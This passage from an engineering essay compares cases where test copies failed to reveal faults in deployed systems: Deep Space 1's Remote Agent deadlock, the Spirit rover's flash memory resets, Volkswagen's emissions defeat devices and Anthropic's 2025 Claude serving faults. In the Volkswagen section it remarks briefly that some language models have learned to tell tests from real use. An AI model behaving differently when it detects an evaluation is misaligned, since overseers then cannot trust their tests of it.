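Garret says a formal proof had ruled out such deadlocks for programs that used only the constructs of his language. A programmer who couldn't get the behaviour he needed that way called a lower-level Lisp function, which bypassed the protection. Garret blames himself for not making the restriction clear. He was recalling events long afterwards, and his version of the recovery, in which the team freed the stuck program and let it continue, conflicts with reports from the time. The 1997 work was also less than a proof, because the researchers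 had not shown that their simplified model preserved every error in the code. But he and the researchers agree on the essential point, that the check did not cover the code that failed.

### The weekend exercise

After the failure, the Remote Agent team gave the Ames group the executive's source code and challenged it to find the fault. The group knew that the failure involved an exchange between a planner process and an executive process, but not where the error was. It gave itself until Monday, when people who knew the answer would return from JPL.

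On Friday 21 May some members began reading the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, puts the whole subsystem at 10,000 lines. On Saturday they gave the extract to colleagues without saying what they suspected. The colleagues built a simplified model in Java, and by Sunday morning the group's tool, Java PathFinder, had translated it for SPIN and found the deadlock.

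The exercise is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that the group would have found the fault before the flight, because its members already knew that a fault existed and roughly what it concerned. People in both halves of the group also recognised the pattern from 1997, and much of the work was ordinary code reading. The 1997 check is more impressive because nobody had yet seen a failure from which they could work out where to look.

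### What the method costs and what it leaves out

For the 1997 check, the researchers spent about 12 person-weeks building the model and about one week running the checks. They had to reduce some 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model by hand, leaving out whatever seemed irrelevant, so SPIN could not find errors in the omitted parts.

Simplifying a model can also introduce errors that the program doesn't have. An event counter that can rise forever gives a model endless states, so in the weekend exercise the group made it return to zero after reaching two. Three signals in a row would then bring the counter back to its old value, so the model could miss events that the real counter would have registered. The deadlock SPIN reported was genuine, but someone had to compare it with the actual code to know that. The group later built a tool that replaced the counter with true-or-false facts,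 such as whether it equals the value a task remembers.

A model also has to include the program's surroundings, which for a spacecraft controller means the messages and faults that might reach it. Any situation the modellers leave out goes unchecked. The rules must be written with equal care. *TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for turning written descriptions into formal specifications, warns that a model checker can pass a specification that asserts nothing.

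Better tools have reduced the labour of formal checking. Lowry reports that his group could analyse 30 lines of code per person per day in 1997 and 1,000 in 2002. *Specula* (2026) describes a system that automatically generates models from a program's code, but a model's results apply to the program only if the model conforms to the code. Bernard and colleagues concluded from the deadlock that formal checking was worth doing for Remote Agent's engines, because later missions could reuse them unchanged.

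Engineers can also avoid the gap between model and code by running the real program and controlling when it switches tasks. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026) contrasts this with stress testing, which uses heavy loads to make rare timings more likely without choosing them. Tools such as CHESS systematically try different task orders, within limits that keep the number manageable. A newer tool, *REINS* (2026), uses AI agents to suggest which interactions might go wrong, then steers the program towards them.

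For Remote Agent, such a tool could have forced a task switch between the check and the wait on an ordinary testbed. Some methods that choose the order of events at random guarantee a minimum chance of finding certain kinds of bug, according to *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025), and companies including Amazon and Microsoft have used controlled testing on a large scale. These methods vary that order for one fixed input, so engineers still have to decide which inputs to try.

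## The Spirit rover, 2004: a test copy without the rover's stored files

On 21 January 2004, NASA's Mars rover Spirit stopped sending data partway through a routine morning. Engineers at JPL ran that day's commands on their best testbeds, and nothing went wrong. The testbeds had the same program and commands as Spirit and much the same hardware, but they lacked the files Spirit had accumulated since launch.

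Spirit had landed on 4 January, three weeks before an identical rover, Opportunity. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Glenn Reeves and Tracy Neilson, is the fullest account of the failure. Reeves, who had led Pathfinder's software team, was the rovers' flight software architect, and Neilson led the work on their fault protection.

### The eighteenth day

On the morning of sol 18 (a sol is a Martian day, slightly longer than a day on Earth), Spirit was calibrating the motor that moves a mirror in one of its instruments while it exchanged data with Earth. Eleven minutes into the session it reported errors in the commands it was receiving, and about five minutes later the signal stopped. The team blamed the bad weather at the ground station in Canberra. Early in the afternoon Spirit answered a command with a beep, a plain radio signal that carries no data, but then it missed a scheduled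 session.

The team spent the next two hours running the command sequences on the highest-fidelity testbeds and checking a few theories. The testing "revealed no suspects", Reeves and Neilson write. Repeating the failed activities had reproduced the Pathfinder reset within a day, but the activities alone were evidently not enough to cause Spirit's failure. The engineers still had a list of possible explanations that included low power, overheating, a faulty radio card and software resets.

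Over the next two days, scraps of data showed that the computer kept restarting, more than 130 times in all according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*. Spirit could not shut itself down at night, so it was draining its batteries. It sent live readings but no recorded ones, so the engineers suspected the memory where it kept its recordings.

### How deleted files used up memory

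Spirit kept its recordings in 256 megabytes of flash memory, which holds its contents when the power is off. Its working memory was 128 megabytes of RAM, which loses its contents at every shutdown. The VxWorks operating system's file library managed the files in flash and, to work faster, kept a table in RAM describing every directory and its files.

A directory is a list with one entry per file. When Spirit deleted a file, the library freed the space the file's contents had used in flash. It kept the entry in the list and changed the first character of the file's name to a code meaning "deleted". A later file in the same directory could reuse the entry. Until then, the table in RAM still reserved a place for it.

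Restarting the computer did not help, because the library rebuilt the table at each start by reading every directory, and it allocated space for deleted entries as well as live ones. The size of the table therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held, which Reeves and Neilson call the "high water mark".

This can differ greatly from the number of files present, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rover has two directories, one for the cruise to Mars and one for work on the surface, and operators have deleted most of the cruise files.

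| Directory | Most files it ever held | Files now | Entries in the RAM table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Surface | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,300 | 350 | 1,300 |

If each entry takes half a kilobyte, the table needs 650 kilobytes, although the 350 files that still exist would need only 175. Deleting the last 50 cruise files would free no memory; the operators would have to remove the cruise directory itself. The rover could put 950 new files in that directory without enlarging the table, but the same files in a new directory would add 475 kilobytes.

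The developers did not know that the library treated deleted files this way. They also thought the number of files would stay within bounds because another part of the software allowed at most 8,192 data products to exist at a time. But that limit did not cap the sum of the directories' past peaks, which determined the size of the table. If ten directories each hold 1,000 files in turn, and operators empty each one before filling the next, there are never more than 1,000 files at once, but the table ends up with 10,000 entries.

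### Sixteen steps to a reset

The library started with 256 kilobytes of RAM for its table. Each time the table filled up, the library took another 256 kilobytes from the computer's free memory, normally a little over 4 megabytes, so it could do this about 16 times. Creating a file worked as well after the fifteenth addition as after the first. Once the free memory ran out, the next request for memory failed.

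Two wrong settings turned this shortage into a breakdown. One let the library keep taking free memory without limit. JPL barred its own programmers from taking memory after start-up, but had not enforced the rule for commercial software. The other setting determined what happened when a request for memory failed. Ideally, the attempt to create the file would simply have failed too. Instead, the memory manager suspended the task that had made the request, without reporting an error. The result was a loop:

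1. The computer starts, and the library rebuilds its table from flash, using up the free memory.
2. A task tries to create a file, and the library needs more memory for the new entry.
3. The request fails, and the memory manager suspends the task.
4. A health monitor finds the suspended task, treats this as a severe error and resets the computer.

On sol 18 the mirror calibration created many files recording the motor's movements, which caused the first reset. Two hours later, a calibration of the main antenna created more of these files and caused another reset. The afternoon beeps had worked because sending a beep did not create a file. The suspended task was also holding a lock on the file system, so other tasks could not read recorded data or complete a shutdown.

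Reeves and Neilson call the library's handling of deleted files the root cause, whereas NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) entry attributes the failure to the settings. This disagreement makes little difference to anyone relying on the testbeds, since a faithful copy of the software would contain both the design flaw and the bad settings. The testbeds lacked enough old files to expose them.

### Why the testbeds had fewer files

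Before the landing, the team held several long rehearsals, called operational readiness tests, in which they tried to run the system as they would on Mars. They took the testbed through launch, cruise and landing, but did not repeat every turn, manoeuvre and communication session of the real flight, so the testbed held fewer files during the rehearsals than Spirit did on its first day on Mars.

The gap widened after landing. During the rehearsals, the software and the procedures for working on the surface were unfinished, which limited what the team could practise. Once the rover was on Mars, its operators soon became skilled enough to plan activities beyond anything they had rehearsed, and these activities produced more files and more kinds of files.

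Spirit also had files from an earlier version of its software. According to Greco and Snyder's *Operational Modification of the Mars Exploration Rovers Flight Software*, JPL completely replaced the launch software in December 2003, about a month before landing. The new version used different directories, and the old ones stayed in flash. In *The trouble with Rover is revealed* (Wilson, 2004), Roger Klemm, who kept track of the rovers' data files, explains that his team's calculations had not allowed for these leftovers. On sol 15 controllers sent Spirit a program to remove them, but only one of its two parts arrived. They planned to resend the other part on sol 19, but the rover failed on sol 18.

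A freshly formatted testbed with the December software installed would have had none of these old directories, even though its programs would have matched the rover's byte for byte. Greco and Snyder also describe separate testbeds for cruise and landing and for driving on the surface. A rover keeps its files from one phase to the next, but somebody has to move them between testbeds.

Soon after the recovery, Reeves gave another reason: the team had tested the system with what it considered the most files the system would ever produce, and had then operated the rover beyond that limit (Rayl, 2004, *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*). Pathfinder's "best case" had been too low in a similar way. However, testing to a higher limit might not have been enough on Spirit, because a test that fills a clean file system with the maximum number of files includes no deleted files, which also took up memory.

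Even a testbed with a copy of every file on the rover could have passed the test. In the example above, an engineer could copy all 350 files to a clean testbed and get the same directory listing. The testbed's table would need 175 kilobytes, which fits in the library's first 256 kilobytes, while the rover's would need 650. To reproduce the rover's condition, the engineer would need an exact image of its flash memory, including the entries for deleted files.

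### The evidence in the rehearsal data

Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything except a longer rehearsal would have exposed the failure, and a rehearsal of more than 11 sols did not fit the project's schedule of only three years from concept to launch. But the warning signs appeared well before the failure. When engineers went back to the data from one of the rehearsals, they found that free memory had been falling during the test.

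Suppose, for illustration, that the library takes another 256 kilobytes of memory every sol and begins with room for 16 such increases. An 11-sol rehearsal would end with room for five more, and it would pass because every activity succeeded. But free memory would be falling steadily, on course to reach zero on sol 16. Engineers who plotted the figures would see this without running a longer test.

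Nobody looked at the memory readings until the rover failed, although Spirit had been sending them since launch. The software gave them a low priority, so only some reached the ground. They arrived in a format that the usual analysis tools could not read, and only a few members of the software team knew that they existed.

Some of the developers had known that the library could expand its memory and considered this a potential problem. They had planned to measure how often it did so during testing and then choose the final settings, but they never finished the work. According to Reeves and Neilson, it did not seem urgent because the tests had shown no errors. The developers were also used to seeing the library borrow memory temporarily and return it, which made a permanent loss easier to overlook.

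This is a more serious failure of testing than the shortage of files. The team could have drawn a graph, even though it could not have recreated seven months of flight on a testbed. The successful rehearsals seem to have made the engineers less likely to draw one, because they saw no problem to investigate and had other urgent work.

### Recovery with the same program

On sol 21 controllers commanded Spirit's software not to use the flash file system. The engineers called this "crippled mode", an idea that dated from Pathfinder. Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004) reports that they tried it on a hunch from the lead software architect, who suspected that the problem arose when the computer loaded the file system at startup.

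In crippled mode, the software created an empty file system in RAM and gave it the same name as the one in flash. The other programs ran as before because they found files by name. The computer started normally, and the resets stopped.

The command was a rescue measure, but it was also a good experiment. Spirit had the same program and processor as an hour earlier, and the main change was that the software now started with no stored files. This was strong evidence that the fault was in the flash memory or the files on it, but it did not show which. For some time the engineers thought the flash hardware might have failed.

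Spirit forgot the command whenever its electronics lost power, so controllers had to send it again each morning. On sol 27 they deleted obsolete files left over from the launch software, together with their directories. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover to Roll Off Ahead of Schedule* gives the number as 1,700, while Klemm recalled about a thousand. Spirit then restarted normally with its flash file system. Because the repeated resets had corrupted some data, the team erased the flash memory on sol 32 and created a new file system. Scientific work resumed the next day.

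The testbeds became useful again once the engineers knew what to reproduce. Mike Deliman, Wind River's engineer for the rovers' operating system, says in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Mike Deliman* that the team realised some of its laboratory testing had not matched conditions on Mars. The team simulated the fault and tested its changes in the laboratory, then sent them to both rovers.

### Opportunity: the same design with a different past

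Opportunity landed about 12 hours after controllers regained control of Spirit. It had the same design, file library and wrong settings as Spirit. While Spirit was running in crippled mode, with its normal mode unusable, Opportunity was taking pictures and preparing to drive off its lander.

Opportunity had just arrived, whereas Spirit had been collecting data on the surface for nearly three weeks. In the notation of the opening section, *f* and *g* were the same but *s* differed. An engineer who knew only that two identical rovers were behaving differently might have wrongly blamed Spirit's hardware, since the program appeared to work on Opportunity.

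Opportunity was working well, but the JPL engineers still considered it at risk. Bridges (2004) reported for the Associated Press that they expected the software problem to affect both rovers for the rest of the mission. By February they had become "aggressive" about deleting Opportunity's files, according to Route Fifty's *Flash* (2004). Comparing the two rovers is therefore not a clean experiment, because nobody left Opportunity alone to see whether it would fail in the same way. It very probably would have failed if its files had built up as Spirit's did, since nothing in its software would have prevented it.

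JPL reformatted Spirit's flash memory again in 2009, after the rover had lost data several times, but did not reformat Opportunity's until September 2014. JPL's *Memory Reformat Planned for Opportunity Mars Rover* (2014) says that Opportunity's computer had reset a dozen times that August, and that the leading suspected cause was flash cells worn out by repeated use. This fault differed from Spirit's in 2004, but it also came from the rover's earlier use. Copying every bit of Opportunity's flash memory to a new chip would not have reproduced a fault of this kind, because the wear is in the chip itself.

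### The 800-kilobyte rule

After the recovery, the project adopted a rule for both rovers that controllers would stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes or less. They also raised the priority of the data containing the memory reading so that it would reach Earth reliably. Files that Earth had received were now to be deleted within 24 hours instead of 48, and controllers removed directories once they were empty.

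If the library starts with 4,096 kilobytes available, 12 steps leave 1,024 and the thirteenth leaves 768. The rule would stop work after the thirteenth step, with room for three more. That margin is large enough only if the rover can't use three steps between one reading and the next. JPL typically communicated with each rover at least once a day, so whether the margin was enough depended on how many files one day's work could create. The mirror calibration on sol 18 showed that a single activity could create a lot of them.

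Unlike a list of forbidden activities, the rule works even if controllers do not know why memory is falling. It would work equally well if some other part of the software were using up the same memory. But controllers must choose the right quantity to watch. Before the failure, the obvious choice was the free space in flash, and Spirit could have had plenty of that while its working memory was running out.

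In April 2004 JPL installed new software on the rovers. At each start, the software removed the entries for deleted files before loading the file system, so old peaks no longer counted. It could also switch to crippled mode by itself after several resets. The team did not add the most obvious repair, a fixed limit on the library's memory, even though Reeves had said in February that the software should have had one. He and Neilson explain that reaching a limit might have exposed new behaviour, and that testing this in every mode of operation would have taken too long. Deep Space 1's managers had refused a patch for much the same reason, but Spirit's team had a number it could monitor instead.

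### Copying a history

Engineers can give a twin the deployed system's past either by copying the stored state or by starting the twin from the same initial state and feeding it every input the deployed system has received since.

Neither copying the stored files nor repeating the inputs was practical for Spirit during the emergency. Its flash file system held 224 megabytes, and the best radio session of those first days returned 73 megabits. At that rate, a full copy would have taken about 25 sessions, even if the rover had been able to read its own files. Repeating the inputs would have meant running a testbed through a seven-month cruise. The engineers could have copied just the directory lists, which alone determined the size of the table, but they would have had to know that before they knew what was wrong.

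A faster method is to age the twin artificially. If a rover creates 200 files a day, it makes 3,600 in 18 days, and a script that creates and deletes ten files a second can do the same in six minutes. A script that fills one directory after another and empties each of them would have exposed Spirit's fault quickly. But creating and deleting a single file 3,600 times in the same directory reuses the same entry every time, so the table never grows.

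The same choice arises with any system that accumulates state, such as a database server that has run for a year or a language model partway through a long conversation. If engineers can copy the accumulated state, they should test the twin with it. If they can't, they need to measure whatever is building up in the deployed system and run the twin until it has accumulated more. For Spirit, this would have meant comparing the rover's free memory on Mars with the lowest level reached on the testbeds, and JPL was already collecting both figures.

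## Volkswagen diesels, 2015: cars that recognised the emissions test

A testbed with an exact copy of the rover's flash memory would have revealed Spirit's fault. A better copy would not have helped with Volkswagen's diesel cars, because even the cars customers were driving passed the official emissions test. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company a notice of violation, formally accusing it of breaking the Clean Air Act. EPA alleged that the cars' software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them.

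The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in normal driving. The company admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

### Type approval as a twin test

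Regulators cannot measure the exhaust of every new car, so they approve a whole model based on tests of a few cars. This is called type approval in Europe and certification in the United States. The test cars have the same engine, exhaust system and software as the ones customers will buy.

The test takes place on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car still while its driven wheels turn against resistance. A driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers the equivalent of 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. The European schedule of the time, the NEDC, lasted 1,180 seconds. Both schedules were public, so any laboratory could repeat a test and every manufacturer faced the same one.

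American regulators also required tests on cars already in use. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for Congress, describes two programmes. Manufacturers had to retest cars after production, and EPA tested a few dozen a year at its own laboratory. Neither programme indicated a problem with the Volkswagens. The cars tested, some driven more than 80,000 kilometres, had wear and stored state that a new test car lacks, but the tests still used the laboratory schedules.

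Regulators had reason to suspect more, because EPA had been catching manufacturers with *defeat devices* since the 1970s. EPA uses the term for anything that weakens a car's emission controls in normal use. Volkswagen was among the companies it accused in 1973.

### How the software identified a test

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed account of the software. It describes the program in the engine computer, which Bosch built and programmed for several carmakers. Each carmaker then set constants to adjust the program for its own models.

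A defeat device needs one part that looks for signs that no test is under way and another that changes how the engine runs. The first part can be simple. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors used the air conditioning as the sign in some Cadillacs. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so when it was on, the engine switched to a fuel mixture that produced too much carbon monoxide.

Volkswagen's version was more elaborate. Bosch's documents call it the "acoustic condition", and in its later form it worked roughly like this:

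1. When the engine starts, the software selects the test settings, provided that temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits.
2. It keeps track of the time and the distance the car has covered.
3. It compares these with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular test schedule could have covered by that time.
4. If the car goes outside one pair of curves, the software rules out that test for the rest of the trip.
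5. Once it has ruled out every test, it switches to the road settings.

As an invented example, suppose one pair of curves allows a distance of between 4 and 7 kilometres after ten minutes. A car on the dynamometer has covered 5.5 kilometres, which is within the limits. A car on a motorway has covered 16 kilometres and a car in a traffic jam 2, so the software rules out that test for both.

The curves allowed for imprecise driving in the laboratory. The pair for FTP-75, for example, followed the schedule to within 4.2 kilometres. If the software mistook an ordinary trip for a test, the car would merely run cleanly for longer than necessary, but failing to recognise a real test might have made the car fail it.

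Volkswagen didn't use the test settings all the time because running cleanly wore out the soot filter faster. One way to reduce NOx is to feed some exhaust back into the engine, but this produces more soot for the filter to trap. New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000.

EPA's notice lists steering wheel position among the software's inputs, along with speed, running time and air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the notice as saying that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". A driver doesn't need to steer on a dynamometer. But Contag and colleagues found the steering check in only four versions of the software, all dated December 2014, when California was already investigating. Most of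 the versions they examined were set up for European tests, which may explain the difference.

### Three cars on the road

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small study that was not designed to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that some European diesels passed their laboratory tests but emitted far more NOx on the road. It paid West Virginia University to measure diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), from the university's team.

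Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), which identified them only by letter. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens; the third was a BMW. None showed a fault code. The team put portable instruments in each car to measure its exhaust as it drove, and planned five routes in California and drove most of them twice. The two Volkswagens also went through the FTP-75 test at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory.

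The limit was 0.04 grams of NOx per kilometre. The table gives the average readings in the same unit, with a dash where there was no measurement.

| Test | Volkswagen A | Volkswagen B | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 | 0.016 | – |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| City, San Diego | 1.48 | 0.68 | – |
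| City, San Francisco | – | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The Los Angeles city route is the most telling because it closely follows the streets whose traffic was the model for the original FTP schedule. The two cars emitted about 45 and 50 times as much NOx on this route as they did in the laboratory test based on those streets.

Ordinary differences between road and laboratory can't account for a gap that large. With instruments and two people on board, the cars were 150 to 180 kilograms heavier than the weight assumed in the official test, but they started each road test with a warm engine, which should have reduced emissions. The team also checked the accuracy of the portable instruments by running them alongside the laboratory's own.

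Volkswagen B then travelled nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, but they met the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a road test confined to such stretches would not have revealed the excess.

Thompson and colleagues suggested engineering explanations for Volkswagen B's results, such as a catalyst that was too small, or injecting less of the fluid that breaks down NOx so that owners would need to refill it less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. They also took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were operating as intended. Both cars were doing what Volkswagen intended, but the researchers had no reason to suspect that this included recognising the test.

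### Why another laboratory test would have passed

The software switched to the road settings only if the car departed from every test schedule programmed into it, but a laboratory would reject any run in which the driver did not keep to the schedule. Any run that could have exposed the software would therefore have been invalid. Even if EPA had put all 590,000 American cars through FTP-75, it would have learned only that they could pass that test.

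Repeating the tests on Deep Space 1 had some value because each extra run had a small chance of exposing the deadlock. On the Volkswagens, repeating the emissions test correctly could not trigger the road settings, and following the test schedule more precisely would only have made the test easier for the software to detect.

The test cars were also accurate copies. In the notation of the opening section, a test car and a customer's car could have the same *f*, *g* and *s* and differ only in *x*, the conditions of the drive. Pathfinder's workload was also part of *x*, but only Volkswagen's software was written to behave differently in a test. The copies were good evidence once someone tested them in the right conditions, since driving two Volkswagens on ordinary roads revealed a problem in hundreds of thousands of others.

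The spacecraft engineers also wanted to find their faults. A public, unchanging test schedule is fair to honest manufacturers, but it lets a dishonest one prepare for exactly what will be tested. Some language models have learned to tell tests from real use without anyone programming them to.

A dynamometer can still expose a defeat device if the tester changes the schedule. Contag and colleagues found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which cleaned its NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds. The NEDC ended seven minutes before that point, so running it twice without stopping the engine would have taken the car well past it. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, had already accused the car of exceeding emission limits after testing it on a dynamometer. Fiat Chrysler had said a week earlier that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory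 test.

### Less predictable tests

A week after the notice, EPA changed its approach. In the letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) warned manufacturers that the agency might test any car for defeat devices under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The Associated Press reported that this would include tests on the road (Daly and Krisher, 2015, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*). Chris Grundler, who ran EPA's transportation office, said the agency would not tell carmakers what the extra tests were, according to the Cars.com article *EPA to test other diesels*.

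Less than six weeks later, EPA accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its larger 3.0-litre diesels as well. The company then admitted that every 3.0-litre diesel model it had sold in the United States since 2009 had one. The timing suggests that the new approach worked quickly, though by then investigators also knew which company to look at.

The European Union made road testing a routine part of type approval. Its Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test measures emissions with portable instruments in ordinary traffic, and a 2018 regulation (available on EUR-Lex) extended it to cars already in use. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) reports that the test significantly reduced NOx from diesel cars. The reduction could have been larger, because the EU at first allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, more than twice the laboratory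 limit of 80.

The RDE test has published boundaries too, and the auditors warn that manufacturers may design cars that are clean within those boundaries but still have high emissions outside them. They suggest testing some cars beyond the boundaries. They expect cost to limit how many tests independent groups can carry out.

A high reading on the road doesn't prove that a car has a defeat device. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan, but the carmakers claimed legal exemptions, which allow a car to reduce its emission controls in some circumstances, for example to protect the engine from damage. Even the BMW in the West Virginia study emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road, and nobody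 had accused BMW of using a defeat device when Yacobucci wrote his briefing.

To find the cause, investigators have to change the test conditions systematically or examine the software. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page describes a seven-step method for changing the conditions, which ICCT tried on two Mercedes-Benz cars. Contag and colleagues instead wrote a tool that searches engine software for pairs of time-and-distance curves. It found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 926 versions they examined, and they estimate that it works at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer. But the tool can find only devices that use such curves, so the researchers had to find Fiat's timer, which had none, by hand.

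A 2023 EU regulation requires new cars to indicate when they are using an auxiliary emission strategy, meaning something other than their normal settings. A tester who gets a high reading can then check whether the car had switched. This should help with openly declared exemptions, but the indicator depends on the car's own software, so a manufacturer willing to hide a defeat device could also program the indicator to stay off.

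## Claude, 2025: the same model on different servers

Volkswagen meant its cars to run differently in a test, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wanted every server to give equally good answers. In August and early September 2025, three faults outside the models themselves made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company's usual tests did not reveal them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains what happened.

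### The serving stack

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. They do nothing until a computer runs them. To answer a user, the computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

The *serving stack* that does this work consists of the hardware, the compilers that translate programs into the hardware's instructions, the routing that assigns each request to a server, and the settings. One important setting, the *temperature*, controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the computer should always pick the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks at random but favours the more probable tokens.

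Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Each kind needed its own optimised code, so different programs used the same weights. Customers reached Claude through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

The twin here is whichever copy of the model Anthropic evaluates, and the deployed system is the whole fleet of servers. An engineer can copy the weights exactly, but the weights are only part of *f*, as defined in the opening section, so two people who select the same model may reach servers with a different *f*.

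### Requests sent to the wrong servers

On 5 August, some short requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. Short requests got worse answers there. At first, the mistake affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers sent more short requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August.

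The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. If one conversation in 100 goes to the wrong server and stays there, the overall error rate is only 1 per cent, but one user gets poor answers throughout and the other 99 have no problem to report. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period.

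Misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, so a tester who reached Sonnet 4 through Google would almost never have encountered the fault.

### Stray characters

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting on its TPUs, which are chips made by Google. The setting occasionally caused tokens that made no sense in context to get a high probability. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not for customers who used them through Amazon's or Google's platforms.

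Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The check should catch another Thai greeting, but it can't catch a wrong English word that looks plausible.

### How the most probable word disappeared

The compiler fault took longer to understand because an earlier fault had the same symptom. Both could remove the most probable token from the list of candidates.

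The earlier fault came from a mismatch between two number formats. Claude calculated its probabilities in bf16, which stores a number in 16 bits. The TPU's processor natively uses fp32, which uses 32 bits and is far more precise. To save time, Google's compiler, XLA, could convert some steps to fp32 and leave others in bf16.

Extra precision sounds harmless, but it can change which token comes first. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512. Take two candidate tokens with nearly equal probabilities:

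| Token | Probability in fp32 | Nearest value in bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4102 | 0.41016 |
| B | 0.4108 | 0.41016 |

A step that works in fp32 ranks B first, but in bf16 A and B tie, so a step that works in bf16 may keep A only because it comes earlier in the list. If the program relies on both steps choosing the same token, it can drop B even though B is the most probable.

The later fault emerged from the attempt to repair this one:

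1. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround for that case.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the mismatched formats and rewrote the code that selects tokens.
3. They released the new code on 26 August and removed the workaround, believing that they had dealt with the cause.
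4. This exposed a fault in *approximate top-k*, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. Its design accepts small errors among the least likely candidates, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

The workaround had been hiding the approximate top-k fault. The engineers had found a real cause of the symptom, so they had no obvious reason to look for another. Earlier tests had shown that the code worked with the workaround in place, but not whether it would work without it.

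A *batch* is a group of requests that a server processes together. Its size depends on how many people are using the service, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The fault also changed depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. This is probably because compilers of this kind produce different machine instructions for different batch sizes and merge neighbouring operations, so adding a debugging step gives the compiler a different program to translate.

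This makes faults hard to investigate on an identical copy, because switching on the tools needed to see a fault could make it go away. Pathfinder's engineers avoided the problem by leaving their trace facility in the flight software.

Anthropic confirmed the fault on the Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 after users reported similar problems. Its engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, after finding that this method was no longer as slow as it had been.

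### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the system by hand, and deployed the change to a small "canary" group first. None of this showed the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one odd word during a calculation may still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that checks only the answer will count it as correct.

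Evaluation scores are also noisy. If the model normally scores 80 per cent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 points. If a misrouted question is 10 percentage points less likely to get a right answer, misrouting 0.8 per cent of the questions lowers the expected score by 0.08 points. The benchmark would need about a million questions before that fall was twice the size of the noise. Even with 16 per cent of questions misrouted, as in the worst hour, the expected fall would be only 1.6 points. And if the evaluators sent their questions straight to a correctly configured server, they would not detect a routing fault however many questions they used.

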